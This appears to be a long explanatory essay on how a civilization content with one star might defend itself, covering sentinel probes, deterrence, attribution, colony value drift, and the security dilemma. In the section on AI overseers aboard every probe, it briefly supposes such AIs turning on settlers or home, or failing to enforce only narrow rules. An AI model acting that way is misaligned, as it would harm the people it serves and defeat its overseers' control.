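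Humans have barely begun to search the solar system for hidden machines, and theirs is the only such search we know of. According to *Information Gain as a Tool for Assessing Biosignature Missions* (2023), only a small fraction of the solar system's volume has been imaged sharply enough to rule out a hidden probe. That makes it easy for a sentinel to hide, but just as easy for a rival's base to hide from the sentinel.

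Hiding also makes it harder for a probe to report home. *Interstellar communication network. I. Overview and assumptions* (2019) points out that a probe in a lunar crater can't see about half the sky, so it can't transmit home if home is in that half. A buried probe would have to dig itself out before transmitting.

Outlying sentinels add only modest warning of projectiles, as any outpost would. They are more useful for recording who arrives in a system and what they build there, because a civilization that relies on retaliation would need that record.

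### The case for deterrence

Watching cannot protect a planet from a laser, so its only protection is that its neighbours prefer not to fire. In *MAD with aliens?*, Korhonen uses reasoning from the Cold War to argue that most would prefer not to.

He argues that a civilization nobody can hurt gains no safety by destroying anyone, so the attackers to worry about are those that are afraid. He thinks the most dangerous of these may be a civilization that can send craft between stars but cannot or will not settle other systems. All its people live on one or a few worlds, so a single fast probe could ruin it. It knows little about its neighbours and cannot check what they tell it. Its leaders might feel threatened by the mere existence of another starfaring species. This is a fair description of a civilization content with one star, so its neighbours have reason to be wary of it even if it never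 expands.

In 1954, American planners faced a similar temptation. A Joint Chiefs of Staff study group briefed President Eisenhower on a plan to provoke a war with the Soviet Union before it had enough thermonuclear weapons to be a serious threat. The logic was that if war had some chance of happening each year, it would come eventually, and a later war would be worse. The United States held back, partly for moral and political reasons and partly because no attack was certain to prevent retaliation.

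Korhonen thinks an interstellar attacker would be even less sure, because it would have to find every important target using old information. If a million civilizations were spread evenly through the galaxy, they would be about 200 light years apart, and the attacker's picture of its victim would be at least 400 years out of date when the weapons arrived. With 100,000 civilizations, the delay would be almost 900 years. The attacker could also misjudge its victim's strength. Korhonen imagines a 16th-century captain who sees the sails of pleasure boats off a modern resort and concludes that his war galleon is safe. An advanced civilization might fake primitive signals as bait, to find out which of its neighbours attack.

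A few thousand survivors could repopulate a planet within centuries, so the attacker would also have to occupy the system for a very long time with machines that hunted them down. Nautilus' *What Military Theory Tells Us About Future Space Warfare* compares this task to getting rid of ants.

He calls everyone outside the original fight "Nth civilizations". Any of them that noticed an unprovoked attack would learn that the attacker was dangerous and might strike it first. They are likely to be colonies or relatives of one side or the other, since intelligent species are probably rare, and relatives would probably be in touch with one another. Even the attacker's own relatives might turn on it, because outsiders taking revenge would be unlikely to distinguish between branches of one species.

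Korhonen combines these obstacles into one estimate. The attacker escapes punishment only if it identifies all the vital targets, hits them hard enough, permanently destroys the victim's ability to retaliate, and has no third civilization able and willing to act against it. So

P(punished) = 1 − P(identified) × P(hit) × P(destroyed) × P(no third civilization acts).

An attacker that is 95% sure of each would still have an 18.5% chance of punishment, and one that is 90% sure would have a 34% chance. For comparison, he notes that strategists have assumed the United States or Russia could deter the other by being able to destroy ten of its cities. The ten largest American cities hold 7.9% of the population, so he suggests that the threat of losing 1% to 10% of everything is a credible deterrent.

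The estimate depends on the confidence levels. An attacker 99% sure of each step has only a 4% chance of being punished. Korhonen also leaves out the danger of not attacking, which a frightened civilization would weigh against the danger of attacking. Let q be the chance that its neighbour will one day destroy it. If punishment would be as bad as being struck first, and an unpunished attack would remove the danger, attacking improves its odds whenever q is greater than the chance of punishment. At 95% confidence, that means any q above 18.5%. A civilization that plans for a billion years and adds up small yearly risks could easily persuade itself that q is higher. Deterrence therefore works well only on a civilization that thinks war is unlikely.

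The risk of punishment also accumulates, which should discourage repeated attacks. If each attack carried an 18.5% chance of punishment, a civilization that struck every neighbour it found would have an 87% chance of being punished at least once in ten attacks. Korhonen grants that none of this would stop aliens who regarded extermination as a sacred duty, or who had made themselves practically invulnerable.

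### What a hidden force has to do

Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a surprise attack, depends on weapons that the attacker can't find. Interstellar space is a good place to hide them. From five light years away, a telescope 10 kilometres wide would collect only about one photon every four hours from a dormant missile that used 100 watts.

People would be harder to hide than the missile, because a habitat of 100 people who each used a million watts would give off a million times as much heat. The civilization's spare copies in deep space might therefore be stored embryos or records, with machinery that stayed dormant until needed. Inhabited refuges would also be fragile. Nautilus reports the astrobiologist Charles Cockell's argument that a large enough hole in a colony's dome would kill thousands, and that this mutual vulnerability could keep the peace between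 human settlements.

A hidden missile can't use the launcher at home, so it has to carry its own fuel and hits with less energy. With Armstrong and Sandberg's fission rocket, a 35-tonne missile could accelerate 2.8 tonnes to a tenth of the speed of light and hit with the energy of about 0.3 gigatons of TNT. A launcher that threw all 35 tonnes at half the speed of light would deliver nearly 400 times as much energy. But ten thousand of the hidden missiles would weigh only about as much as one loaded supertanker. If the enemy stopped 99.9% of them, ten would get through on average, each five or six times as powerful as the largest bomb ever exploded. That would come close to the Cold War standard of destroying ten cities, but an enemy that had scattered its people around its star would lose much less.

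The force also needs a rule for when to fire. *Colder Wars* suggests a fleet that listens for a constant broadcast from home and sets off for revenge if the broadcast stops. Making the response automatic solves a problem specific to a civilization that values only its home, which would have nothing to gain from revenge once its home was gone. But the fleet could also attack by mistake. If the broadcast had a one in a million chance each year of failing by accident, the fleet would have a 63% chance of setting off within a million years without any attack on its home. It would also need a target, and the loss of the broadcast wouldn't identify the attacker.

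### An attack with no return address

Gwern's main objection to deterrence in space is that a victim may not be able to tell who attacked it. On Earth, satellites can trace a missile to the country that launched it, and the isotopes in fallout can identify the maker of a smuggled bomb, so every nuclear power knows it will be blamed for its weapons. *Colder Wars* gives the example of an attacker that sneaks into the victim's own Kuiper Belt, the ring of icy bodies beyond Neptune, and pushes one of them inward. The debris would show only that the body came from the victim's own system. Worse, system A could steal a comet from system B and throw it at system C, which would then retaliate against B.

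The local version would be hard to hide. To drop a comet with the mass of Halley's onto the Earth from 40 astronomical units away, an attacker would have to slow it by about 3.7 kilometres a second. Doing that over ten years would take at least a quarter of humanity's present power use. If the engines gave off that much power as visible light, a good amateur telescope on Earth could see it. The comet would then take some 46 years to fall. If the defender had disabled the engines, changing the comet's velocity by about a centimetre a second early in the fall would make it miss. An attacker could use weaker engines and the planets' gravity to redirect the comet, but that would take longer and give the defender more time to notice.

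Breaking up an incoming body helps if it is done early enough. If an interceptor shatters the body a year before impact and the pieces drift apart at 10 metres a second, they will spread over a disc about 50 times as wide as the Earth, and about 0.04% of them will hit. Gwern argues that breaking it up doesn't help, because a billion tonnes of fragments still hit as hard as a billion tonnes of ice, which is true if the breakup happens in the last few minutes. His stronger point is that an attacker can put lasers on the comet too, and that they only have to hold out until impact.

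Fast attacks are easier to trace. A laser's light comes straight from its source, and few neighbours would have a star's power to run one. A projectile at half the speed of light flies almost in a straight line, so telescopes that detect it also show where it came from. Turning sharply enough to hide its origin would take at least as much fuel as stopping, about a million times the mass of the payload with a fission rocket. An attacker who wants to stay anonymous therefore has to use a slow attack or launch from somebody else's system, which takes years of construction where a sentinel or the owners might be watching. So a civilization that relies on deterrence gets more from its sentinels than from extra missiles.

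Experience on Earth suggests that investigators are better at identifying attackers than attackers hope. The political scientists Lieber and Press found that, over a decade, investigators identified those responsible for 97% of terrorist attacks that killed ten or more people on the soil of the United States or a major ally. Lieber credits phone intercepts, computer surveillance, informants and tips from allies, rather than laboratory work. A civilization with one star could use none of these methods across light years, except perhaps tips from allies. Investigators on Earth also have a short list of suspects, because few countries sponsor terrorism. A civilization might have a short list too, if few others live nearby, but it can't know that the list is complete.

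Retaliating on weak evidence is dangerous, but waiting for proof invites attack. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this problem for cyberwarfare. Several attackers may strike a defender, who wants to punish only the guilty but gets a noisy signal of who attacked. In the model, some better information helps, such as fewer false alarms. However, deterrence weakens if the defender detects more attacks whose source is hard to identify, or insists on too much certainty. The defender does better if it can commit to a rule in advance, though the best rule isn't always to retaliate more after every signal. An automatic fleet would commit a civilization to a rule in advance, and firing at the likeliest suspect whenever the fleet loses contact with home would be a bad one.

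### Witnesses nobody has seen

Korhonen's third civilizations also help answer Gwern, because an attacker that fools its victim may not fool everyone. But they are the least certain part of the argument, since nobody knows whether they exist.

Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, try to find reassurance in that uncertainty. The "dark forest", from Liu Cixin's novel, is a universe in which every civilization hides and attacks any other it finds. Jebari and Asker argue that finding one civilization nearby would suggest that there are many unseen ones and that something is keeping them from destroying one another. Two civilizations that both reasoned this way could avoid a war caused by mutual suspicion. The paper leaves open what the restraining mechanism is.

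Civilizations that fear each other may still cooperate. *Dark Forest Theory* proves that the novel's two axioms, finite resources and the priority of survival, do not imply that a civilization must stay silent and destroy whatever it discovers. Sufficiently patient players can keep the peace if each will stop cooperating after a betrayal. But that proof is about repeated games, and a civilization destroyed in the first round can't respond. Hidden forces and spare copies matter partly because they let a civilization survive an attack and respond to it.

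In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, Dam (2026) is more cautious about what unseen witnesses imply. In his model, a civilization has found a neighbour and must attack, collaborate or do neither. It wants to survive for as many time steps as possible, and it can never be sure that it has found everyone. In one case, the neighbour is certain to keep attacking, and each of its attacks succeeds 99% of the time. The civilization's own strikes succeed 90% of the time, and it has a 90% chance of surviving a step in which nobody attacks it. Over three steps, it is alive for an average of 2.63 steps if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing.

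So striking looks obviously right. But an unseen third party might destroy the aggressor, then help the civilization if it had held back and attack it if it had not. Dam works out how likely the civilization may think it is that some unseen party acts before the case for striking stops being safe against every such possibility. If m is the advantage of the better course when no outsider acts, a the chance of getting through a quiet step and n the number of later steps, the limit is

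m / (m + a(n − 1)).

Here m is 0.722, a is 0.9 and n is 2, which gives a limit of 44.5%. Over 200 later steps the limit falls to 3.9%. It stays below one half for every course, however much the civilization knows about its neighbour.

A contented civilization is planning over very many steps, so it should distrust any argument for a first strike that leaves out everyone but the neighbour it faces. The same theorem undermines arguments for restraint that ignore outsiders. But Dam allows the outsiders to behave in any way, and a civilization with some reason to think that witnesses punish aggressors more often than they reward them would still have a good reason to hold back.

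### When does a sentinel stop being harmless?

To last for millions of years, a probe that only watches would have to mine material and make its own spare parts, and a machine that can do that has most of the abilities it needs to copy itself. Lane goes further and expects advanced civilizations to use "super von Neumann probes", which could make other kinds of probes and devices as well as copies of themselves. Such a sentinel could become a police force or an army if it received new orders or its goals drifted.

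A contented civilization doesn't need that ability, because it can keep replacing simple probes. If each probe lasted 10,000 years, one launch every 30 years would keep a probe in, or on its way to, each of the 339 systems within 32.6 light years. At 1% of light speed, the probes sent furthest would spend about a third of their lives in transit. The energy needed would be trivial, and the civilization could stop the programme at any time.

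Even a simple probe could do serious damage on arrival. A 10-kilogram craft that failed to brake from 1% of light speed would hit with the energy of about 11 kilotons of TNT, not far short of the Hiroshima bomb. Korhonen warns that a flyby of a supposedly empty system might accidentally damage a civilization hiding there, and that it might see no alternative but to strike back. He wants mission planners to be sure beyond reasonable doubt that the target system is uninhabited or that the probe won't look dangerous.

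The neighbours would also have trouble telling a simple sentinel from one that carried replicators. If Armstrong and Sandberg are right that a replicator might weigh 30 grams, a 10-kilogram craft could carry more than 300 of them. If a sentinel sat in the open, the neighbours could take it apart and see that it contained no factory. They would be more suspicious of one they found buried in a crater.

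## Would a civilization's own colonies become its rivals?

A sentinel can report that somebody has arrived in a neighbouring system, but it can't stop them from staying. Settlers might be able to, because they could build lasers and factories, repair them for as long as their star lasted, and deal with an intruder without waiting for orders. If the settlers stopped being loyal, they would still have these abilities, and they would be a few light years from the planet they had gone out to protect.

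### How far a government can reach

Orders to a colony take years to arrive, so a government might station troops there to enforce its wishes. A reader of Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson's blog, asked why a garrison 25 light years away would keep obeying. If its commander asked for replacements, the request would take 25 years to reach home, and the replacements would need another 250 years to arrive at a tenth of the speed of light. By then the garrison would consist of the original soldiers' distant descendants, who had never lived anywhere else. Another reader argued that imperial Rome stopped expanding because conquest produced rich, popular generals who threatened the emperor.

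Kevin Kohler used the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires to try to estimate how far a government can reach. According to Gottlieb's *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* (2023), Kohler thinks a government can cope if messages take up to three months one way and armies take up to six. Gottlieb puts the edge of the governable region at about six light-months, though three would better fit Kohler's limit on messages. Even the nearest star is eight to seventeen times as far away as these limits allow.

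The astrobiologist Milan Ćirković is more optimistic. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019), he writes that delays of years or decades are comparable to those of ancient empires, especially if people live much longer than they do now. Kohler's figures are in months, so the comparison depends heavily on the longer lives. If a government can tolerate a delay of three months when people live 70 years, and that limit grows in proportion to lifespan, people would have to live about 1,200 years to govern a colony at the nearest star, and 14,000 years to govern one 50 light years away. Events in the colony would also have to slow down in proportion.

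Meanwhile, the settlers would change. The philosopher Émile Torres argues in *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018) that natural selection would slowly adapt people to each new planet, and that settlers who redesigned their own bodies and brains would change much faster. Each settlement would also develop its own languages, religions and governments. Torres thinks some populations might eventually doubt that others were conscious, and so feel no obligation towards them.

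### Drift and breakaway

Value drift is a group's gradual shift away from its founders' goals. A breakaway colony stops obeying its founders or sharing their goals. Drift often leads a colony to break away, but it could drift for centuries while still following orders.

A colony could also break away even if its values never drifted from those of its founders. Suppose the founders want only a safe home star. Settlers who inherited that wish exactly would want their own star to be safe, and the nearest power able to threaten it would be the founders. To prevent this, the founders would have to raise settlers who cared more about a star they had never seen than about their own.

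Settling a neighbouring system for defence makes it harder for outsiders to take, but the colony itself may turn hostile. At the rate of betrayal assumed earlier, a buffer of ten armed settlements would produce a hostile neighbour about once every million years. The buffer makes the founders safer only if dangerous outsiders would otherwise arrive more often than that. We know of no sign that aliens have settled our solar system in its 4.5 billion years, but this is limited evidence that such arrivals are rare, because humans would probably not exist if aliens had settled here.

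A hostile colony might also be a worse enemy than an unrelated civilization, because it would know where the founders keep their telescopes, habitats and hidden missiles. But the two sides would start with a shared language and history, which should make early quarrels easier to settle.

### Selection for haste

Drift could go any way, but Hanson argued in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* that repeated settlement pushes it in one direction. In his model, colonists land at an "oasis", such as a star with usable resources. They grow there, then launch "seeds" that start more colonies further out. Some colonies wait longer than others before launching.

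For example, suppose every seed travels 10 light years at half the speed of light, which takes 20 years. Patient colonies grow for 1,000 years before launching their own seeds, and impatient ones for 100. After 5,100 years, the patient colonies will have spread 50 light years, across about 1,250 systems, and the impatient ones about 420 light years, across some 740,000. Even if only one colony was impatient at first, its descendants could soon hold nearly all the settled systems.

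A colony can launch too early, because it needs time to gather material for seeds and many seeds fail on the way. Hanson found that each colony at the very front of the expansion launches just enough seeds for one to survive on average, so if one in a thousand gets through, it launches a thousand. A colony that waits to build more falls behind, and a line of colonies that launches fewer dies out.

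Founders who wanted a single star could therefore end up with descendants who rush from system to system, the kind of expanders the buffer was supposed to keep away. The fastest would be moving away from home, so they would be less likely to attack it than to strip the surrounding region of resources and alarm whoever lived further out.

Hanson's result holds only if colonists' values vary or can change, colonies are free to act on those values, and expansion takes enough steps outward for the fastest colonists to pull ahead. He also ignores differences in how hard systems are to defend. A ring of colonies that could not launch anything would not start this process.

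### Two steps or a hundred

Armstrong and Sandberg replied that Hanson modelled expansion as short jumps between colonies, as in human exploration on Earth. The direct launches they propose would need only two or three generations of copying, which leaves little opportunity for selection. They think this would also make the expansion easier to control centrally.

Suppose each new colony has a 99% chance of keeping the goals of the one that founded it. After n generations, the chance that a given colony still has the original goals is 0.99ⁿ. The last column of the table shows how much simple error-checking could improve those odds. Each probe carries three copies of its instructions and follows the version that at least two of them share. If each copy has a chance p of becoming corrupted, independently of the others, this check fails with probability 3p² − 2p³, or about 0.03% when p is 1%.

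| Generations of copying | Goals intact, one copy of the instructions | Goals intact, three copies and a vote |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 97% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 74% |

Direct launches greatly reduce the number of generations, but not the number of colonies. With one copy of the instructions, the chance that every colony in a single generation stays faithful is 90% for 10 colonies and 3% for the 339 systems within 32.6 light years. To be 99% sure that all 9,800 colonies within 100 light years would stay faithful, the founders would need a failure rate of about one in a million per colony.

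Values can also change inside a colony that never founds another. If a new generation replaces the old one every 25 years, and each has a 99% chance of keeping its parents' goals, the colony has only a 37% chance of holding its founders' goals after 2,500 years. The home population's goals would drift too, and at the same rate the chance that neither had changed is about 13%. Armstrong and Sandberg's reply therefore applies well to machines that seldom copy themselves, but much less to settlements of people.

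Error-checking also preserves only the wording of the instructions. Suppose a guard has orders to prevent unauthorised building, and refugees dig a shelter on an asteroid. The guard has to decide whether that counts as building, and another guard with identical instructions might decide differently. The more intelligent a guard has to be, the less its stored instructions determine what it will do.

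### Would a central power forbid settlement?

In a later blog post, *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson points out that human organisations have grown steadily in size and scope, and thinks a strong world government is likely within a few centuries. It would manage economic competition, population growth and value drift. Independent colonies could undo all of that by letting their populations explode and their values change, and by outcompeting industries at home. They would also lower the status of leaders at home.

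Those people would want either to ban colonies or to keep them under tight control. Hanson thinks control would be very hard. If distant colonists had to wait for central approval, they could hardly make decisions at all, and if they took part in government as equals, they would slow it down for everyone. A single group that escaped and began to expand could cancel out every success elsewhere. This "single failure problem" gets worse with more colonies, greater distances and better technology. So he expects a strong temptation to ban settlement beyond some manageable limit. (He also thinks that if any UFOs are alien craft, their makers have probably enforced such a ban for millions of years, but that is a big if.)

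In Hanson's view, a ban would put a civilization at a great disadvantage if it ever met a grabby one, but rulers might give little weight to a meeting perhaps a billion years away. The disadvantage should matter more to a civilization that plans for its star's whole lifetime. But a modest buffer would not remove it, since a civilization with a galaxy's power could overwhelm a thousand systems even if defence were far easier than attack. Only an enormous expansion would help against such an enemy, and an expansion that large is the most likely to produce runaway colonies.

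One reader raised a more practical objection, noting that thousands of people a year escape from North Korea, the country with the strictest limits on emigration. The reader asked what kind of tyranny could reduce that number to zero forever. If one ship evaded the ban every thousand years, a thousand would get away in a million years. Police probes in other systems could catch them, but only while the civilization kept control of the probes.

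### Descendants at war

The political scientist Daniel Deudney made a broader case against settling space in his book *Dark Skies* (2020). According to Gottlieb, he describes six ways in which expansion could bring catastrophe. Wars could become more violent, natural threats could worsen, and governments could become totalitarian or relax their restraints on dangerous technology. Settlers could diverge until they were effectively aliens, and new technologies could create unforeseen "monsters". Deudney thinks space colonization fails his test for any technology. According to Centauri Dreams' review of the book (2020), the test is to pursue a technology if it offers great reward for minor risk and forbid it if the risk is greater than the reward.

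Gottlieb takes the danger from divergence seriously but doubts that colonies would add much to it, because people could change themselves with implants and nanotechnology on Earth, and research in remote colonies might be safer. That argument works for laboratory accidents but is less reassuring about a neighbour with a star's power, and a government can watch its own population far more closely than people ten light years away. The planetary scientist Ian Crawford accepts that the risks of interplanetary war and tyranny are serious but argues in *Brightening the Skies* that people could reduce them.

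Torres leaves out aliens and considers only enemies descended from humans. Torres argues that populations would trust one another less as they diverged, and no authority would be close enough to step in. Like Gwern, Torres doubts that deterrence would work, since a victim might have billions of suspects. Torres concludes in an academic paper, quoted in Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), that every second of delay in colonizing space is "immensely desirable".

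Ćirković replies that aggression and territoriality come from natural selection, and that descendants who design themselves will have left these traits behind. This is a good answer to the idea that settlers would carry old hatreds into space. But in Torres's argument, colonies go to war mainly because each fears what the others might do, and even peaceful populations can have that fear.

Like Wiblin, he thinks that defenders would have an overwhelming advantage and that plunder would not justify the trip, partly because billions of other stars would be undefended. He expects zealots to find it easier to spread their beliefs by radio than by conquest. That is only partly reassuring for a civilization with colonies, because a rival could also win over its settlers by radio.

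His moral objection is stronger. Humans will become more diverse on Earth too, so anyone who wants to prevent dangerous diversity would have to suppress it there as well. He argues that the worst atrocities in history came from attempts to impose uniformity.

Ćirković adds that if humans stay at home, other species will take the galaxy. If weapons were as powerful as Torres believes, any of those species could destroy an Earth-bound humanity. This repeats the case for pre-emption, which is in tension with Ćirković's own view of war. If defenders have an overwhelming advantage, a breakaway colony can do little harm, but a contented civilization has little need for colonies because it can defend itself at home. If attackers have the advantage, the civilization has more reason to control nearby systems but also more to fear from the settlers it sends. Armed colonies make it safer only if they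 are much less likely to attack than outsiders.

### Disasters that spread

A colony could also destroy its founders by accident, or for reasons that have nothing to do with them. Jordan Stone's *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) lists disasters that might start in one system and spread to all the others. One is self-replicating machines that hunt down life. Another is strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact. A third is vacuum decay, in which empty space would fall into a more stable state and destroy everything in a bubble growing at almost the speed of light. Nobody knows whether vacuum decay could happen, but Stone guesses there is a 50% chance that it could.

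If N independent systems each have a yearly chance u of starting such a disaster, the chance that at least one has done so after t years is

1 − e^(−Nut).

Suppose u is one in a trillion. A civilization with one system would have a 0.1% chance of destroying itself this way in a billion years. If it founded ten independent colonies, the chance would be 1.1%. With 100 million independent systems, a disaster would come after about 10,000 years on average. Spreading out protects a species from local disasters but makes this kind more likely.

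One reader replied that a civilization able to settle the stars would almost certainly have created a superintelligent AI first. The AI would govern everything the civilization held, so no colony could start such a disaster, and backup copies would make local damage less important. Stone answered that the first interstellar mission might leave before such an AI existed. A later, faster mission could probably catch up with it, but the settlers might reject an AI government, so Stone would rather avoid interstellar travel until somebody solves the problem.

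Stone wants a government that travels with the settlers or ahead of them, and that nobody can overthrow or avoid. It would have to know every route to disaster, see everything relevant that anyone did and have the power to stop it, which Stone admits is basically a description of God.

### An overseer on every ship

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent AI to enforce a short list of rules, because punishment from outside would come too late. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only protects people and their property. The AI would monitor industry and the creation of other AIs closely enough that nobody in the colony could overpower it, and any probe leaving the colony would have to carry a copy of it. Otherwise, the settlers could govern themselves as they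 liked.

The overseers would enforce rules against seizing other people's resources, destroying the universe and creating suffering on an astronomical scale. The most useful rule for a contented civilization would be one against attacking its home system. The ban on unguarded launches would prevent the race that Hanson describes. Updates to the rules would still take years to arrive, but the overseers could enforce the existing ones immediately.

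Forethought acknowledges that a bad set of rules might be hard to change, that the surveillance would have to be extensive, and that a bug shared by every overseer would affect every colony. Using several designs would avoid a shared bug but raise the chance that at least one design was flawed. If each design has a 1% chance of a flaw that lets settlers escape control, ten colonies with the same design have a 1% chance of all being uncontrolled, while ten colonies with different designs have a 9.6% chance that at least one is. A single hostile neighbour could be fatal to a civilization with one home, so it might be better off with one thoroughly tested design.

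Alternatively, it could put two overseers of different designs in each colony and let either one stop a launch. The chance that both had the flaw would be only 0.01%, but there would be twice as many machines that might turn on the settlers or on home. Forethought would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees, which nobody can give yet, that the overseers would enforce only the narrow rules.

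### What could a contented civilization send instead?

An overseer is worth its risks to people who want to live among the stars. A civilization that wants only one star could avoid most of the problem by sending simple sentinel probes instead of people and replacing them from home when they wore out. Because the probes would not be copied in distant systems, they would have no descendants to protect and no factories to turn against their makers. They might still fail or send false reports, but a probe that can only watch would have little means to rebel.

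If the civilization also wanted guards, it could give them fixed instructions, stored in several error-checked copies, and let them build only what they need to repair themselves. A few guards would be better than thousands, since each one adds a chance of failure. The civilization should also prefer guards that do nothing when their instructions are unclear, even though they would sometimes let an intruder settle.

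A ban on settlement would complete this policy. The contented majority would lose almost nothing, because they do not want the other stars. The burden would fall on the minority who do. They could still have a great deal of room, because Kohler's three light-months is about 16,000 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. People who wanted different laws, bodies or religions could live in habitats 1,000 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. These would be only six light-days from home, so a message could be answered within a fortnight.

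Spare copies of the civilization are harder to keep without creating potential rivals, because a copy in another system is a colony. One solution would be to send only dormant embryos or records, to be activated if a broadcast from home stopped for a very long time. If the alarm was genuine, the home civilization would be gone, so the new colony could not become its rival. A false alarm would create an unwanted colony, but that is much less serious than a fleet retaliating by mistake.

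## What happens when two defensive civilizations meet?

A civilization that sends out only a few guards and sentinels limits the danger from its own settlers, but it may have a neighbour that is just as careful. Suppose two such civilizations live 10 light years apart, with an empty system halfway between them. Neither wants anything in the system, but each would prefer to keep the other's machines out of it.

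### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Where groups live side by side with no authority above them, each has to worry about attack, so it gathers power to protect itself. That makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst too. This can happen even if nobody wants conquest. The historian Herbert Butterfield described a very similar problem in 1951. According to *To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place* (2008), he saw no prospect of leaders overcoming the mutual suspicion behind it.

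Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, asked why, in that case, anyone is still alive. He answered that the dilemma is much worse in some situations than in others, and that two variables explain much of the difference. The first is whether defence has the advantage over offence. If it does, one side's gain in safety reduces the other's only a little, and the other can make up the loss with a smaller response. The second is whether people can tell defensive weapons and policies from offensive ones. If they can, a state can make itself safer without frightening others.

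Suppose one civilization puts a probe in the halfway system and builds a base that eventually captures the star's power. A projectile launched from there at 90% of light speed would give the neighbour less than seven months' warning, instead of 13 months if launched from the builder's home. A laser aimed at the neighbour's mobile habitats would rely on information 10 years old instead of 20, so it would have to cover only a quarter of the area. Against a planet, the base adds little if the builder already has a star's power at home, because an array 18 kilometres wide in its own system could do the same damage. The base therefore makes a neighbour that has scattered its people a good deal less safe, but matters less to one that mainly wants its planet to survive, because that planet was already exposed.

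If the neighbour could inspect a police probe, it could tell from the size of the laser whether the probe was a guard or an interstellar weapon. A laser 10 metres wide could focus on a spot a metre in radius from 8,000 kilometres away, which would be useful against an intruder's base on an asteroid. At five light years, its beam would be more than 11 million kilometres wide and harmless. But most police probes would still fail the inspection, because the factory that repairs them could also build a larger laser.

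The table shows what the two variables together imply for the halfway system.

| | The neighbour can tell a guard from a forward base | The neighbour cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Defence has the advantage | Both sides can post guards without alarming each other | A guard causes some alarm, but a small response restores the neighbour's safety |
| Offence has the advantage | Guards give little protection, but anyone preparing to attack gives itself away | Moving first looks safest, even to a civilization that wants nothing |

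Jervis writes that in the last case, states that are content with what they have must act like aggressors. They would gladly give up expansion in return for a guarantee of safety, but nobody can give them one.

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, and worst at some intermediate balance rather than when offence is strongest. Civilizations at neighbouring stars could be in that intermediate range, since a defender has good odds against invaders but poor odds against a laser aimed at its planet.

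People also tend to overlook how they appear to others. During the Senate hearings on the NATO treaty in 1949, Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which only burglars need fear. Jervis uses the comparison to show how a state that is sure of its own good intentions takes any objection as proof of guilt. The owner of a police probe could easily make the same mistake. Mistaking an aggressor for a frightened state is dangerous too. British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, partly because they understood how frightened states can stumble into war.

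### Claim or refrain

Suppose each civilization must decide whether to claim the halfway system without knowing what the other has decided. This is realistic, since each sees the other as it was ten years ago. The numbers below measure how well each side does, with its own result first and its neighbour's second.

| | Neighbour refrains | Neighbour claims |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
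| Claim | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A lone claimant gets 3 instead of 4 because it has a guard to supervise and a frightened neighbour. If the neighbour refrains with probability q, refraining is worth 4q on average, and claiming is worth

3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q.

Refraining is better only if q, the probability that the other civilization also refrains, is above two thirds. Both civilizations would most like the system to stay empty, but each will claim it if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that the other will.

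Jervis uses the same order of preferences, which comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody runs off after a rabbit. He found a real example in a British army memorandum of 1903 about a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum considered what would happen if only Britain built one, only Russia did, or both did, and it recommended building. It never mentioned the possibility that neither would build. Claiming looks just as obvious in the table above if you ignore the top left cell, where neither civilization claims.

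If Armstrong and Sandberg are right that grabbing first always minimises risk, that cell stays the same but the 3 must rise. A lone claimant would be safer than one of two civilizations that both stay home, so its result must be higher than 4, say 5. Claiming is then better whatever the neighbour does, since 5 beats 4 and 2 beats 0. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players reason correctly and end up with 2 each when they could have had 4. A civilization with unbounded values could easily reach 5, because it wants the system's resources. For a contented one, the whole gain over 4 would have to come from safety.

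The best reason to change these payoffs is that, as Jervis points out, leaders cannot bind their successors. A neighbour that refrains today may claim the system in ten thousand years. Let x be the chance that it eventually does so and catches the other side unprepared, leaving the other side with 0. Mutual restraint is then worth 4(1 − x), which is less than the 3 from claiming alone once x passes 25%. If the yearly chance is one in a million, that takes about 290,000 years. For a civilization sure to notice in time to claim as well, the worst outcome would be 2 instead of 0, so restraint would be worth more than 3 until the chance of a claim reached 50%. But the lone claimant's 3 would not last forever either, since its guards might drift from their purpose and its neighbour might attack. The comparison depends on which arrangement would decay faster, which nobody knows.

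A civilization also has more reason to claim when it has more neighbours. *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (Naudé, 2023) quotes Miller and Felton, who argued in 2017 that even a peaceful species should colonize its neighbourhood in case evolution produces an imperialistic race somewhere. If 5% of civilizations always claim, the chance that all neighbours would refrain is 70% with seven neighbours, which is just enough to justify restraint, and 66% with eight, which is just too low.

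The result that matters most, according to Jervis, is what happens to the side that refrains while the other doesn't. If that result is s, refraining is best when q is above

(2 − s) / (3 − s).

If s, the payoff for refraining while the neighbour expands, is 1, a civilization needs only an even chance that its neighbour will refrain. If s is −10, because a lone refrainer is likely to be destroyed, it needs a 92% chance. Jervis compares Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was an island and could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria had strong powers on every side, so it interfered in its neighbours' politics at the first sign of trouble. A civilization with scattered habitats and hidden reserves around its star is more like Britain.

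A defensive civilization would also gain if its neighbour became harder to destroy. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, some American analysts argued that both sides would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better, since a country that can survive a first strike has less reason to launch one.

### Reciprocal fear

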